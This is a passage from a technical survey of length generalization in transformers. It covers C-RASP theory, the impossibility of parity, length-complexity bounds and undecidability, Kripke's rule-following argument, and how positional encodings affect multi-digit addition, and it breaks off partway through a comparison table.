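One weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program for a task does not show that none exists. RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, which makes it difficult to prove that there isn't one. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with an extended version of C-RASP, a small language of counts and comparisons.

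A C-RASP program computes values at each position of the input. It can check which symbol is there, count the earlier positions at which some condition holds, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep. It amounts to the following:

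1. At each position, subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening brackets so far. Call the result the height.
2. Mark the position as an error if the height is below 0 or above 4.
3. At the end, accept the string if there are no errors and the height is 0.

| String | Height after each symbol | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (()()) | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | accepted |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | rejected, because a bracket closes before it opens |
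| ((((())))) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | rejected, because the nesting is five deep |

The program has to check every position because a heuristic that compares only the totals would accept the second string, which has as many opening as closing brackets. Without the upper limit of 4, the same program recognises balanced brackets of any depth.

A transformer can run this program with the same weights at any length. If a token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the result is an average that gives the shares of opening and closing brackets. Comparing these shares gives the same answer as comparing the counts. In a string of 1,000 brackets, however, one unmatched bracket changes the difference between the shares by only a thousandth, so a real network will eventually make mistakes. Huang and colleagues avoid this in their theory by letting the network store such values with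 unlimited precision.

### Why parity has no such program

Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can compute parity. The first part of the proof considers strings that consist only of 1s and programs that do not use positions:

1. The basic facts are the same everywhere, since every symbol is a 1.
2. The count of positions where such a fact holds either stays at zero or grows by one at each step. Sums and differences of these counts therefore follow straight lines.
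3. A straight line crosses a threshold at most once. Every comparison between counts therefore becomes permanently true or permanently false from some length on.
4. A program can also count the positions where such a comparison is true. From that length on, these counts follow straight lines too, so the same reasoning applies to the next level of the program, and to every level after that.

The program therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of 1s, whereas the correct answer changes with every additional 1.

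C-RASP programs can also use some information about position, such as whether a position is even, which is enough to solve the task for strings of 1s alone. The second part of the proof therefore places the 1s at regular intervals, with 0s in between. The interval is a multiple of the length of every cycle the program uses and is longer than any neighbourhood it examines. Every 1 then has the same surroundings and the same place in each cycle, so the program again cannot distinguish an even number of 1s from an odd one.

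A related argument covers copying and addition. In the transformers this theory describes, processing the second half of an input uses at most a number of bits proportional to log N from the first half, where N is the length of each half. This is because attention depends mainly on which symbols occur and how often, which the network can summarise with counts. Copying an arbitrary string of N symbols requires all of them, which for long strings is far more information than the counts contain.

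### The learning theorem

A transformer will not necessarily learn a program that it can run. Huang and colleagues proved a connection between the two for an idealised learner. For each length n, this learner considers transformers that can take inputs of up to n symbols and keeps only those that give the correct output for every input of up to n/2 symbols. From these, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

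The measure of complexity, called a regularizer, adds up the number of layers and attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer), the number of bits of precision, and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty for attention that depends on position alone:

sum over all layers, heads and positions j of (score between positions 1 and j)²

where the score comes only from the positional encodings. The penalty discourages attention between distant positions that never occurred together in training. The learner may also choose only transformers whose use of the encodings depends on relative position, so that the same method applies wherever in the window the input begins.

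By the theorem, if a C-RASP program computes the task, there is some length N₀ such that for every n above N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols. Its training examples had at most n/2 symbols. In the proof, the existence of a program keeps the complexity below a fixed limit for every n, and only finitely many different algorithms fit under this limit. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training examples include all of those lengths, only correct algorithms are left.

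Huang and colleagues proved that no such limit exists for copying arbitrary strings or for addition. The learner can still fit the training examples, but it needs an ever more complex transformer as the examples get longer.

Real training differs from this because gradient descent does not minimise this measure of complexity, and nobody can train on every possible input up to a given length. Huang and colleagues argue, however, that the usual starting weights tend to keep the position penalty small. The theorem also does not give N₀, and Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate such a bound from the size of the program. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect success on some tasks, but no guarantee about a particular trained network.

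### How well the theory predicted trained networks

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark, on which LSTMs had done well and transformers had produced puzzling results. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. They then trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. A string counted as correct only if the network predicted the possible next symbols correctly at every step. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages with a program and failed on the other four. Results on eight other tasks, including parity and the two kinds of copying, also agreed with the theory. So did the results for transformers without a positional encoding, for which the theory allows only programs that do not use positions.

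Other measures of difficulty were worse at predicting whether transformers would generalise. Dot-depth, a standard measure for regular languages, is 12 for brackets nested at most twelve deep, where transformers generalised, but only 2 for a language where they failed. That language contains every string of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A person or an LSTM only has to remember the most recent 0 or 1, but a transformer has to find it among any number of 2s, and counting does not help with that.

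The experiment is a limited test of the theory. Huang and colleagues searched for training settings that worked well up to length 100, so only lengths 101 to 150 were new, and 150 is just three times the training length. A network that drifts slowly, like the LSTM that could count to 256, would have passed. The failures are harder to blame on the setup, because the networks had enough positional encodings for the longest inputs, and random shifts during training ensured that all of these encodings were trained. For parity, Huang and colleagues also varied the number of 1s evenly, so the training strings were not all about half 1s.

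### Correct up to a fixed length

All 17 languages are within a transformer's reach at any given length, including the four it failed to learn for longer strings. The reason is in Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, who studied how transformers imitate automata. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time:

new state = δ(old state, symbol)

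where δ is a fixed table. For parity, the states are "even" and "odd", and each 1 switches between them. A recurrent network can simply apply the table once per symbol. A transformer with six layers cannot do this for a string of 1,000 symbols, so it has to find a method with fewer successive steps. Liu and colleagues call such a method a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the string.

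One shortcut works for every automaton. Instead of following the state, the network works out what each pair of neighbouring symbols does to any state, then combines the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, it goes like this:

1. The pairs contain 1, 2, 1 and 1 ones, so their effects are switch, stay, switch, switch.
2. Combining neighbours gives switch for the first half and stay for the second.
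3. Combining the halves gives switch, so the number of 1s is odd.

Eight symbols take three rounds, and 1,024 symbols take ten. If each round needs one layer, a ten-layer transformer can handle every string of 1,024 symbols, but a string of 2,048 needs an eleventh layer.

Parity has an even shorter shortcut, which needs only one layer. Attention adds up the 1s, and the feedforward part of the layer determines whether the total is odd, using a function that switches between two values with each additional 1. If the training strings contain at most 40 ones, the network has to learn 39 changes of direction, and nothing in the data makes it continue the pattern beyond 40 ones. Xu and colleagues showed that feedforward networks tend to continue in a straight line outside their training range. Such a network would be right on every string with up to 40 ones, including more than a trillion strings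 of length 40, but would start making errors soon after that number.

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training produced shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, and that the shortcuts generalised poorly to unseen lengths. When they trained transformers to write out the automaton's states in order, with attention that favoured recent symbols, the networks learned the step-by-step method instead.

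A shortcut that stops working at some length is a heuristic by the definition used here, since it fails on longer inputs. Unlike a table of memorised answers or a rule that ignores long carries, it computes the answer by a valid method and works on every input up to that length. A failed test on longer strings shows that the network has no general algorithm, but not that it was guessing or memorising within its training range.

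Transformers can therefore fail to learn a task for all lengths even when some transformer can compute it at each fixed length. For such a task, strings of 50 symbols and strings of 100 need different weights, and training on the shorter strings does not favor the weights needed for the longer ones. A single C-RASP program has to work for every length, which may be why C-RASP predicts extrapolation better than theories of what transformers can compute.

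### Looking for a shared method inside the training range

If a network learns a separate method for each length, this should affect how much training data it needs. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to look for a general method without testing on longer inputs. The main task was to add up a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by m, which is parity when m = 2.

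For each length n, they searched for the smallest number of examples, N(n), from which a network could learn the task at that length alone. They also determined the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together, N(joint), and defined the sharing factor as

κ = [N(2) + N(3) + … + N(L)] / N(joint)

Suppose the network needs 1,000 examples to learn each of nine lengths on its own. If it learns one method that works for all of them, 1,000 examples in total might be enough, and κ would be 9. If it learns nine separate methods, it needs 9,000, and κ is 1. A value below 1 means the lengths interfere with each other, so training a separate network for each length would take less data.

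For m = 5 and lengths up to 10, the transformers had sharing factors near or below 1 for every form of training example. The lowest was 0.28, when the network read the whole sequence and then wrote out all the running totals before giving the answer. In that case, learning all lengths together took about three and a half times as much data as learning each separately. LSTMs and another type of recurrent network had factors well above 1 when trained on final answers alone or on a running total after each number.

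The difference is also large for parity. To learn it from final answers on strings of length 2 to 10, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples, more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings, while an LSTM needed 21. With lengths up to 20, the LSTM needed 64 examples, and the transformer failed even with the largest training set.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the combinations of network and training format with a high sharing factor also worked on longer sequences, while those with a factor of 1 or less failed. This supports the usual reading of the extrapolation test, because unfamiliar positions and accumulating errors at new lengths do not affect the sharing factor. A transformer that fails on longer strings of this kind probably never learned a shared method. The evidence is indirect, since the factor is calculated by comparing many separately trained networks and does not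 show what any one of them computes.

Recurrent networks do not always use the same method for short and long sequences either. When they had to read the whole sequence before writing the running totals, their factor fell to about 1, and they too failed on longer sequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to limited memory, since the network has to store every number it has read until the end, and its fixed-size state cannot hold a sequence of unlimited length.

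## How long the test inputs must be to rule out every rival program

The LSTM that counted correctly up to runs of 256 would have passed any test that stopped at 200. Longer strings exposed it, but the same doubt arises at every length, because some rule always gives the right answers up to that length and wrong ones beyond it. The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now gives 125 as the answer to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

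x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. The sceptic can also move the threshold or change the 5, so infinitely many other functions fit too. Kripke considers several facts that might settle which function the person meant, including the person's dispositions and the simplicity of addition, and rejects them all (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact.

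Someone testing a neural network has an easier problem, because the weights determine what the network answers to 68 + 57 and the tester can run it to find out. The only difficulty is that nobody can run it on every pair of numbers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to extrapolation tests and conclude that success on a finite set of new inputs does not establish that a model has learned the rule. They also think nobody should expect models to have learned rules from finite examples. This second claim goes further than the argument supports, because the examples are not the only influence on which rule a network learns.

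Assumptions about the function can reduce the number of rivals. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, study functions on lists that give the same result whether one deletes certain values before or after applying the function. Reversing a list is an example. If a function has this property, treats all values alike, and turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it must put any two elements in reverse order, so it can only turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2]. A single example of length two therefore determines its output for lists of every length. Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could question the assumption. With a trained network, someone would have to build the property into the design or show that it also holds for long lists.

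### Rivals of limited size

Another approach is to limit the size of the rivals. Only finitely many programs have a size of at most c. If two of them compute different functions, they disagree on some string, and there is a shortest string on which they disagree. The length complexity is the greatest of these shortest lengths over all pairs of programs:

N(c) = max over P and Q of [ min length of a string w with P(w) ≠ Q(w) ]

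where P and Q are programs of size at most c that compute different functions. If a network's program and the correct one both have a size of at most c, and they agree on every string of up to N(c) symbols, they are identical.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* introduced this measure and showed that no learner can guarantee finding the right program using only strings shorter than N(c). A learner that is given the answers for all strings up to length N(c), and picks the smallest program that fits them, always finds the right one. If the strings are any shorter, two different programs fit the same answers, and every learner will be wrong about one of them.

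For some kinds of program, short test inputs are enough. Two automata with at most c states behave identically on all strings if they agree on every string of up to 2c − 2 symbols. With ten states, this means 18 symbols, or 524,287 binary strings, which a computer can check easily. The automaton for parity has two states, so seven strings are enough to tell it apart from every other automaton of that size. But the transformers that learned parity only up to a fixed length would also get those seven strings right. They fail on longer strings because they are not two-state automata, which are the only programs the seven-string guarantee covers.

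### A rival that is ten bits longer

Programs that count can hide a difference for much longer. Take a program P that accepts strings with more a's than b's, and a rival Q that does the same except when the surplus is exactly 1,000:

P: #a − #b > 0
Q: #a − #b > 0, and #a − #b ≠ 1,000

where #a and #b are the numbers of a's and b's. A surplus of 1,000 takes at least 1,000 symbols, so the programs agree on every shorter string. The shortest string that exposes Q consists of 1,000 a's. Yet apart from the extra comparison itself, Q is only ten bits longer than P, because 1,000 has ten binary digits. With twenty bits, the exception could lie beyond a million. Every additional bit in the program can double the length that a test has to reach.

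Reaching that length is not enough if the strings are random. In a random string of 10,000 symbols, the surplus is typically around 100, and the chance that it is exactly 1,000 is about 1 in 10^24. The chance is greatest at a length of one million, where it is only about 1 in 2,000. A test that varies the surplus directly would find the exception with a string of 1,000 symbols.

### Why no general formula exists

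P and Q are programs in C-RASP, the language of counts and comparisons from the previous section. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* bounds the length complexity for two simple parts of this language. For programs that make a single comparison between counts, with constants no greater than T, the length complexity is at most proportional to T². The second bound covers some programs of depth two, in which one count depends on another. For example, a program might count the positions at which the a's so far outnumber the b's.

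Yang and colleagues proved that no computable bound covers all programs of depth two or more. The earlier paper had shown that if an upper limit on N(c) were computable, a computer could decide whether any two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to that limit. Yang and colleagues therefore only needed to show that no algorithm can decide equivalence.

To do so, they translate Diophantine equations into programs. These are polynomial equations for which one looks for solutions in whole numbers. The mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. The translation works as follows:

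1. Break the equation into small ones of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z.
2. Let the number of times a letter occurs in a string stand for the value of a variable. The equation x + y = z then becomes a simple comparison of counts, #x + #y = #z.
3. For multiplication, accept only strings with a special pattern. For 3 · 2 = 6, the string is xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y, without the spaces. It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters are markers that let the program check that all blocks have the same length. At every y, the z's so far must exceed the Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y the two must be equal.
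4. Join the strings for all the small equations, with a separator between them, and require each variable to have the same value throughout.

The resulting program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If the equation has no solution, the program is equivalent to one that rejects everything. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore decide which Diophantine equations have solutions, which no algorithm can do. Checking the pattern at every position requires one count inside another, so the proof needs depth two.

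The equation x² − 61y² = 1 shows how long the test inputs may have to be. Its smallest solution with y greater than zero is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The program for this equation is short, but any string it accepts must contain a letter for each unit of x², so it has more than 3 × 10^18 symbols. On all shorter strings, the program behaves exactly like one that rejects everything. Mathematicians can calculate the length for this equation, but across all equations the lengths grow faster than any computable function of the program's size, even though N(c) is finite for each c.

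### Transformers with fixed precision

Yang and colleagues also found that one part of C-RASP, the positive fragment, does have a computable bound. Its programs can add counts and compare the total with a fixed number, as in "at least five a's". They cannot subtract one count from another, so they cannot check whether a string has more a's than b's. The positive fragment recognises the same languages as transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, even inside attention.

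Its length complexity is exponential in the size of the program. The proof translates a program into a simpler logic that cannot count and can only express whether something was true at an earlier position. "At least five a's" becomes a chain of five a's, each at an earlier position than the last. A threshold of 1,000 takes ten bits to write in the original program but about a thousand steps in the translation, so the translation can be exponentially longer. By an older theorem, if a formula in the simpler logic accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the formula's size. The proof applies this to the translation of a program that accepts exactly the strings on which P and Q disagree. If P and Q disagree on any string, they therefore disagree on one that is at most exponentially long in the size of the original program.

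No better bound is possible in general. With a one-letter alphabet, a program that accepts only the string of length n needs about log n bits to store n. That string is the only input that distinguishes the program from one that rejects everything.

Henry and colleagues derived bounds directly from the size of the network, for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. They compare a trained network, the student, with another transformer, the teacher, that computes the correct function. If the two agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. C is the smaller of two numbers:

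C₀ = r [ L_s D_s |F|^(d_s + 1) + L_t D_t |F|^(d_t + 1) ] + 1

C₁ = the number of ways to choose |Σ| items from r L_s + |Σ|

The subscripts s and t stand for student and teacher. L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers the network keeps for each token, and d is how many of them each attention head uses. |F| is the number of values a rounded number can take, |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and r is a constant that depends on the precision.

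The proof combines the two transformers into one automaton that tracks whether they have disagreed. Once a token is in the input, it stays there and later tokens can always attend to it, so the automaton can never return to a state it has left. Each token either keeps the automaton in its current state or moves it to a new one, and it can move at most C times. In a shortest string that leads to a disagreement, every token must cause a move, because deleting one that did not would give a shorter string with the same result. The string therefore has at most C tokens.

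C can be extremely large for real networks. With 16-bit numbers and 64 numbers per attention head, the term |F|^(d + 1) alone is about 10^313. C₁ can be much smaller when the alphabet is small, but it also grows with the precision. Henry and colleagues present their results as predictions about how the required length grows, and acknowledge that the results do not yet give realistic lengths for particular networks.

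### A few long strings or many short ones

Nobody can check all strings of up to C symbols unless C is small, so Henry and colleagues also consider random samples. Suppose the student and teacher disagree on at most a share ε of all strings of up to K symbols. If K is large enough, they disagree on less than 3ε of the strings at every greater maximum length too. The condition is

K ≥ |Σ| ( C + log(1/ε) + √( log²(1/ε) + 2C log(1/ε) ) )

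With two symbols, C = 10 and ε = 1%, this gives K = 51. An error rate of 1% on strings of up to 51 symbols would then guarantee an error rate below 3% at any length.

Their main result shows how the number of training strings and their length trade off. The student trains on N random strings of up to K symbols and fits them all perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on longer strings is then at most

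ρB / ( N · a_C(K) )

B measures how much data the task requires. It grows with the size of the two networks, the precision and the confidence demanded (a smaller δ). For an alphabet of s symbols, ρ is s/(s − 1), which is 2 for two symbols and close to 1 for large alphabets. The last factor, a_C(K), is the probability of at least C successes in K independent attempts, each with a 1/s chance of success. A random string of K symbols has at least this probability of taking the automaton as far as it will ever go. Only strings that get this far show how the target behaves on long inputs.

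Take two symbols and C = 10, and suppose that 1,000 very long strings would be enough for some target error rate. The formula then gives the following requirements:

| Maximum length K | a_C(K) | Strings needed | Symbols in total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024,000 | 10,240,000 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6,600 | 99,000 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1,700 | 34,000 |
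| 25 | 0.89 | 1,130 | 28,000 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings by a factor of about 600. Beyond 25, longer strings add little and the total rises again. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, but Henry and colleagues also constructed tasks in which the expected error is at least B/(8N · a_C(K)), for a suitable B. The trade-off in those tasks is therefore not a by-product of the proof.

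The experiments tested the prediction on ordinary 32-bit transformers, trained by gradient descent with ten random seeds per setting, and kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly. In one task, the network had to report whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. No 14-letter string can contain them all, and only about one in 335,000 random 15-letter strings does. About 60% of random 50-letter strings do. In the other tasks, the network had to detect whether a string contained enough alternating blocks of a's and b's, or list the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

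When tested on strings five times the training length, networks trained on fewer, longer strings often did better than networks trained on more, shorter strings with the same total number of symbols. Tasks that needed a larger teacher also needed more and longer strings. The size of the student mattered much less than expected from the theory, so the bounds are evidently too loose for large networks.

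### Long strings with short descriptions

Under the exponential bound for the positive fragment, a program of size c can require test strings of up to 2^c symbols, and there are roughly 2 to the power 2^c binary strings up to that length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of them don't need to be checked. The paper compresses repeated parts of a string, so that 1,000 a's become "a" with the number 1,000 in binary. For the positive fragment, and for programs of depth one, any two different programs disagree on some string whose compressed length is at most polynomial in their size. Only exponentially many strings have such a short compressed form, so the number to check is exponential instead of doubly exponential.

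For example, the string that separates P and Q has 1,000 symbols but compresses to a few symbols and ten bits.

No C-RASP program computes parity, but one can accept strings in which the number of a's is even and at most 2k, by listing the permitted numbers (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k). The theory therefore predicts that transformers will eventually learn this limited version of parity for all lengths, yet in experiments they fail even at moderate values of k. Zetzsche and colleagues use the result to suggest that they may fail because the list makes the program's size grow with k, so that the bound on the number of training strings is exponential in k. Checking only that there are more than k a's takes a program of about log k bits, and the bound is polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on this second task. However, these are upper bounds, so they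 do not prove that limited parity requires so many examples.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these bounds have to cover the hardest pair of programs of a given size, and most tasks in extrapolation tests are far from the hardest. Yang and colleagues note that trained transformers can generalise to strings several times longer than those in training, but always get worse once the strings are long enough. They suggest that this may be partly because any learner could need unfeasibly long strings. That can hardly explain failures on simple tasks. Accepting strings with more a's than b's takes a single comparison with very small constants, so by the T² bound a learner that prefers small programs would need only short strings. If a trained network fails at this task on long strings, the likelier causes are imprecise weights or a training method that does not prefer small programs.

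Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer a measure closer to imprecision. For a small one-layer transformer, they calculate the share of all possible weight settings, within fixed limits, that solves a task exactly on every input of length n. They also trained such networks on strings of up to 51 symbols, with 20 seeds per task, and tested them at ten times that length, where chance accuracy is 50%.

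| Task | Share of exact solutions at length n | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | constant | 100% |
| Report which of two symbols is more common | proportional to 1/(n log n) | 83% |
| Report the symbol at a given position | proportional to 1/n³ | 60% |
| Same, with a redesigned positional encoding | proportional to 1/n | 85% |

For the first task, a fixed share of weight settings works at every length, so a network that has learned short strings has a good chance of being right on long ones. In the second, as with the nested brackets, a one-symbol difference is a smaller fraction of a longer string, so weights precise enough for 51 symbols may not be precise enough for 510. In the third, errors in the attention scores grow with the square of the position. Zhu and Chiang redesigned the encoding to remove that growth, which raised accuracy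 from 60% to 85%. The share of weight settings that work did not always predict the accuracy ranking. With another positional encoding, that share shrinks much faster for the second task, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%.

This approach also suggests why a rival like Q is unlikely in practice. A network could make an exception at a surplus of exactly 1,000, but its weights would need very precise values, and no shorter training example would push them toward those values. Rivals that gradually drift from the correct answer or stop working just past the training range are much more plausible. Extrapolation tests can detect these at moderate lengths, so the tests are informative even though no finite test rules out every rival.

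The theory still helps in choosing test inputs. A test should vary the quantities that determine the answer, such as the surplus of a's, because these stay within a narrow range in random strings, even long ones. It should also include long inputs with short descriptions. The Neural GPU failed on two inputs of this kind, a row of nines plus 1 and a 2 preceded by 99 zeros. Zetzsche and colleagues proved nothing about addition, but a search through short descriptions would have found both failures quickly. It also helps to calculate how many training strings contain the event that decides the answer. If almost none do, a failure on longer strings is little evidence of what the network could have learned.

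A finite set of tests can amount to a proof if researchers know that the network behaves like a small machine, as they did for the recursive networks of 2017. Nobody has established anything similar for most trained transformers, so a perfect score on inputs of 1,000 symbols doesn't guarantee one at 10,000.

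## Addition in transformers: how the encoding of position decides the result

The Neural GPU learned to line up matching digits at every length tested, but usually failed on long carries. For transformers, lining up the digits has been the harder part. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups trained transformers on random sums. Some failed on numbers one digit longer than those in training, while others were still correct at 200 digits. Much of the difference came from how the researchers encoded the digits' positions.

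### What each step has to look up

Most of these transformers write their answer one digit at a time. In the normal order, they have to begin with the leftmost digit, although column addition begins on the right. Many researchers therefore reverse the digits, so that 57 + 68 = 125 becomes 75 + 86 = 521. The steps are then as follows:

| Digit written | Normal order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
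| First | 1, because 5 + 6 is at least 10 | 5, from 7 + 8 = 15 |
| Second | 2, from 5 + 6 and the carry from 7 + 8 | 2, from 5 + 6 and the carry from the previous column |
| Third | 5, from 7 + 8 | 1, the carry from the previous column |

In the normal order, a digit can depend on every column to its right. In 57 + 48, the tens add to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. In the reversed order, each step needs only one column and the carry from the column before.

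The network doesn't write the carry down, but it can work it out from three digits, as Cho, Cha and colleagues explain in *Position Coupling* (2024). These are the two digits being added in the previous column and the answer digit already written there. If the two digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there is none. If they add up to 9, there is a carry only if the written digit is 0. In 653 + 49, the tens digits are 5 and 4 and the written digit is 0, so there was a carry from the units and there is another to the hundreds.

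To add two numbers, the network has to find the right digits to combine. In the reversed sum 75 + 86 = 521, the 7 is at position 1 and the 8 is at position 4. The network predicts the first digit of its answer at the equals sign, which is at position 6, so the digits it needs are 5 and 2 places back. The same distances work for the second digit. With 40-digit numbers, however, the distances are 81 and 40, and with 100-digit numbers they are 201 and 100. Longer sums bring new distances as well as new positions, so a relative encoding does not automatically solve the problem.

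### Absolute and relative encodings

In 2021, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin investigated the limits of transformers on simple arithmetic. Attempts to extrapolate to larger numbers had been disappointing until then, according to *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers on 5,000 sums of numbers with up to five digits. Their networks read the whole sum and output all the digits of the answer at once, in the normal order.

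All the networks were perfect on new five-digit sums. With absolute encodings, the best network got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none with ten digits or more. With relative encodings, the best scores were 99.9% at ten digits, 98.3% at fifteen and 21.3% at twenty. But relative encodings did not always work this well. Across eight combinations of encoding, network size and design, accuracy at fifteen digits ranged from 0% to 98.3%.

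The input format helped the relative encodings. Jelassi and colleagues padded all numbers to the length used in the test, so matching digits in two numbers of equal length were always the same distance apart. For the absolute encodings, the padding meant that the later positions never contained a digit during training.

To test whether carrying was the obstacle, they also trained networks to add without carries, so that 99 + 35 gives 24. Networks with absolute encodings still failed on longer numbers, while those with relative encodings succeeded. The absolute-encoding networks tended to get only the five leftmost digits right, the positions they had learned. During training, these networks seemed to learn each position separately, whereas the relative-encoding networks learned all the middle digits together. The absolute-encoding networks therefore resemble the hypothetical network that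 memorised a separate small table for each column.

Untrained positions may not be the only cause. When it had to give only the last two digits of the sum, a network with absolute encodings got 73% of ten-digit sums right. Jelassi and colleagues concluded that these networks mainly have trouble with answers longer than those in training.

In the same year, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that decoder-only transformers with no position encoding extrapolated better on simple algorithmic tasks than those with specialised encodings. On addition, however, transformers without position encoding extrapolated only to 1.125 times the training length, according to Zhou, Alon and colleagues.

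### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou, Alon and colleagues divided addition into two steps: finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. Adding the digits involves only a finite number of cases, so they expected finding them to be the main difficulty. Their best method combined reversed digits with three techniques that help the model find the right ones.

One aid was a relative encoding called FIRE. It adds the following term to the attention score between positions i and j:

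b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i)) ), with ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

Here f is a small learned network, and c and L are learned constants. The fraction that f receives always lies between 0 and 1, however long the sum is. During training, the researchers also gave the tokens random increasing position numbers, drawn from a range larger than the test would need.

The third aid was index hints, which came from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues. These are letters that label the columns. With reversed digits and a spare zero for the final carry, 57 + 68 = 125 becomes

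a7b5c0 + a8b6c0 = a5b2c1

To find the digits it has to add, the network can now look for two earlier copies of the same letter.

After training on up to 40 digits, the best of ten networks got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. With the other three options, one of which was no position encoding, even the best of ten clearly lost accuracy beyond 60 digits. Without the letters, all four options failed on longer sums, and two did poorly even on 40-digit ones. The researchers found that when networks trained on up to ten digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added correctly but used digits next to the right ones.

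The result also depended on the length of the training sums. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate at all. Those trained on up to 20 reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and only those trained on up to 40 reached 100. If the experiment had stopped at training sums of 10 or 20 digits, the same method would have appeared to fail.

To find out why results varied so much between seeds, Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. Both affected the results, though some starting weights did well with nearly any ordering. Making the network larger did not reliably help, since one with 5 million weights got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than one with 268 million.

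### Giving matching digits the same position

Index hints make the input twice as long, and the network has to predict the letters as well as the digits. McLeish and colleagues put the same information into the positional encoding instead. Their Abacus embeddings number each digit from the start of its own number:

| Token | 7 | 5 | + | 8 | 6 | = | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
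| Absolute position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

To write the next digit, the network finds the digits whose position number is one higher than the latest token's. This works the same way in sums of any length.

The network still has to learn a vector for every position number. McLeish and colleagues therefore started the numbering at a random value between 1 and 100 during training, using the same start for the two numbers and their answer. A network trained only on 20-digit numbers could then learn vectors for about 120 positions. Five such networks, which applied the same block of layers twice, got at least 95% of 120-digit sums right.

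The networks could not handle longer numbers because there were no more trained position vectors. When the researchers changed the largest starting value to 25, 50 or 75, the length the networks could handle changed with it. With larger starting values, networks trained on 30 or 40 digits went beyond 200, but they had trouble with the highest position numbers, which had rarely come up in training. The cause of the failure is clear in this case, since changing the largest starting value moved the limit.

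Cho and colleagues independently developed almost the same method, which they called position coupling. They trained networks on sums of up to 30 digits, with eight runs per setting. Median accuracy was above 95% at 200 digits, the longest length they tested. Training on 10 digits was enough to reach 70 digits. A network with a single layer could do this, and deeper ones were no better.

Networks with an ordinary absolute encoding did not extrapolate well, although the encoding began at a random starting point so that training covered every position. Networks with no position encoding did not extrapolate well either. Training the later positions is therefore not enough, because the network also needs a way to tell which digits belong together.

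Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is the number of values it keeps for each token. With d = 41, this is already 4,094 digits. With one layer and no encoding, addition is impossible. Such a network gives the same first digit for any two inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order, provided the last token is the same. It cannot distinguish 57 + 68 from 75 + 86, although the answers are 125 and 161. At best, it could get 6.2% of three-digit sums right and 0.13% of five-digit sums.

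### Opposite verdicts on the same task

| Experiment | Encoding | Trained up to | Accuracy on longer sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | absolute | 5 digits | 3% at 6 digits, 0% at 10 (best network) |
| Same | relative | 5 digits | 98% at 15 digits (best network) |
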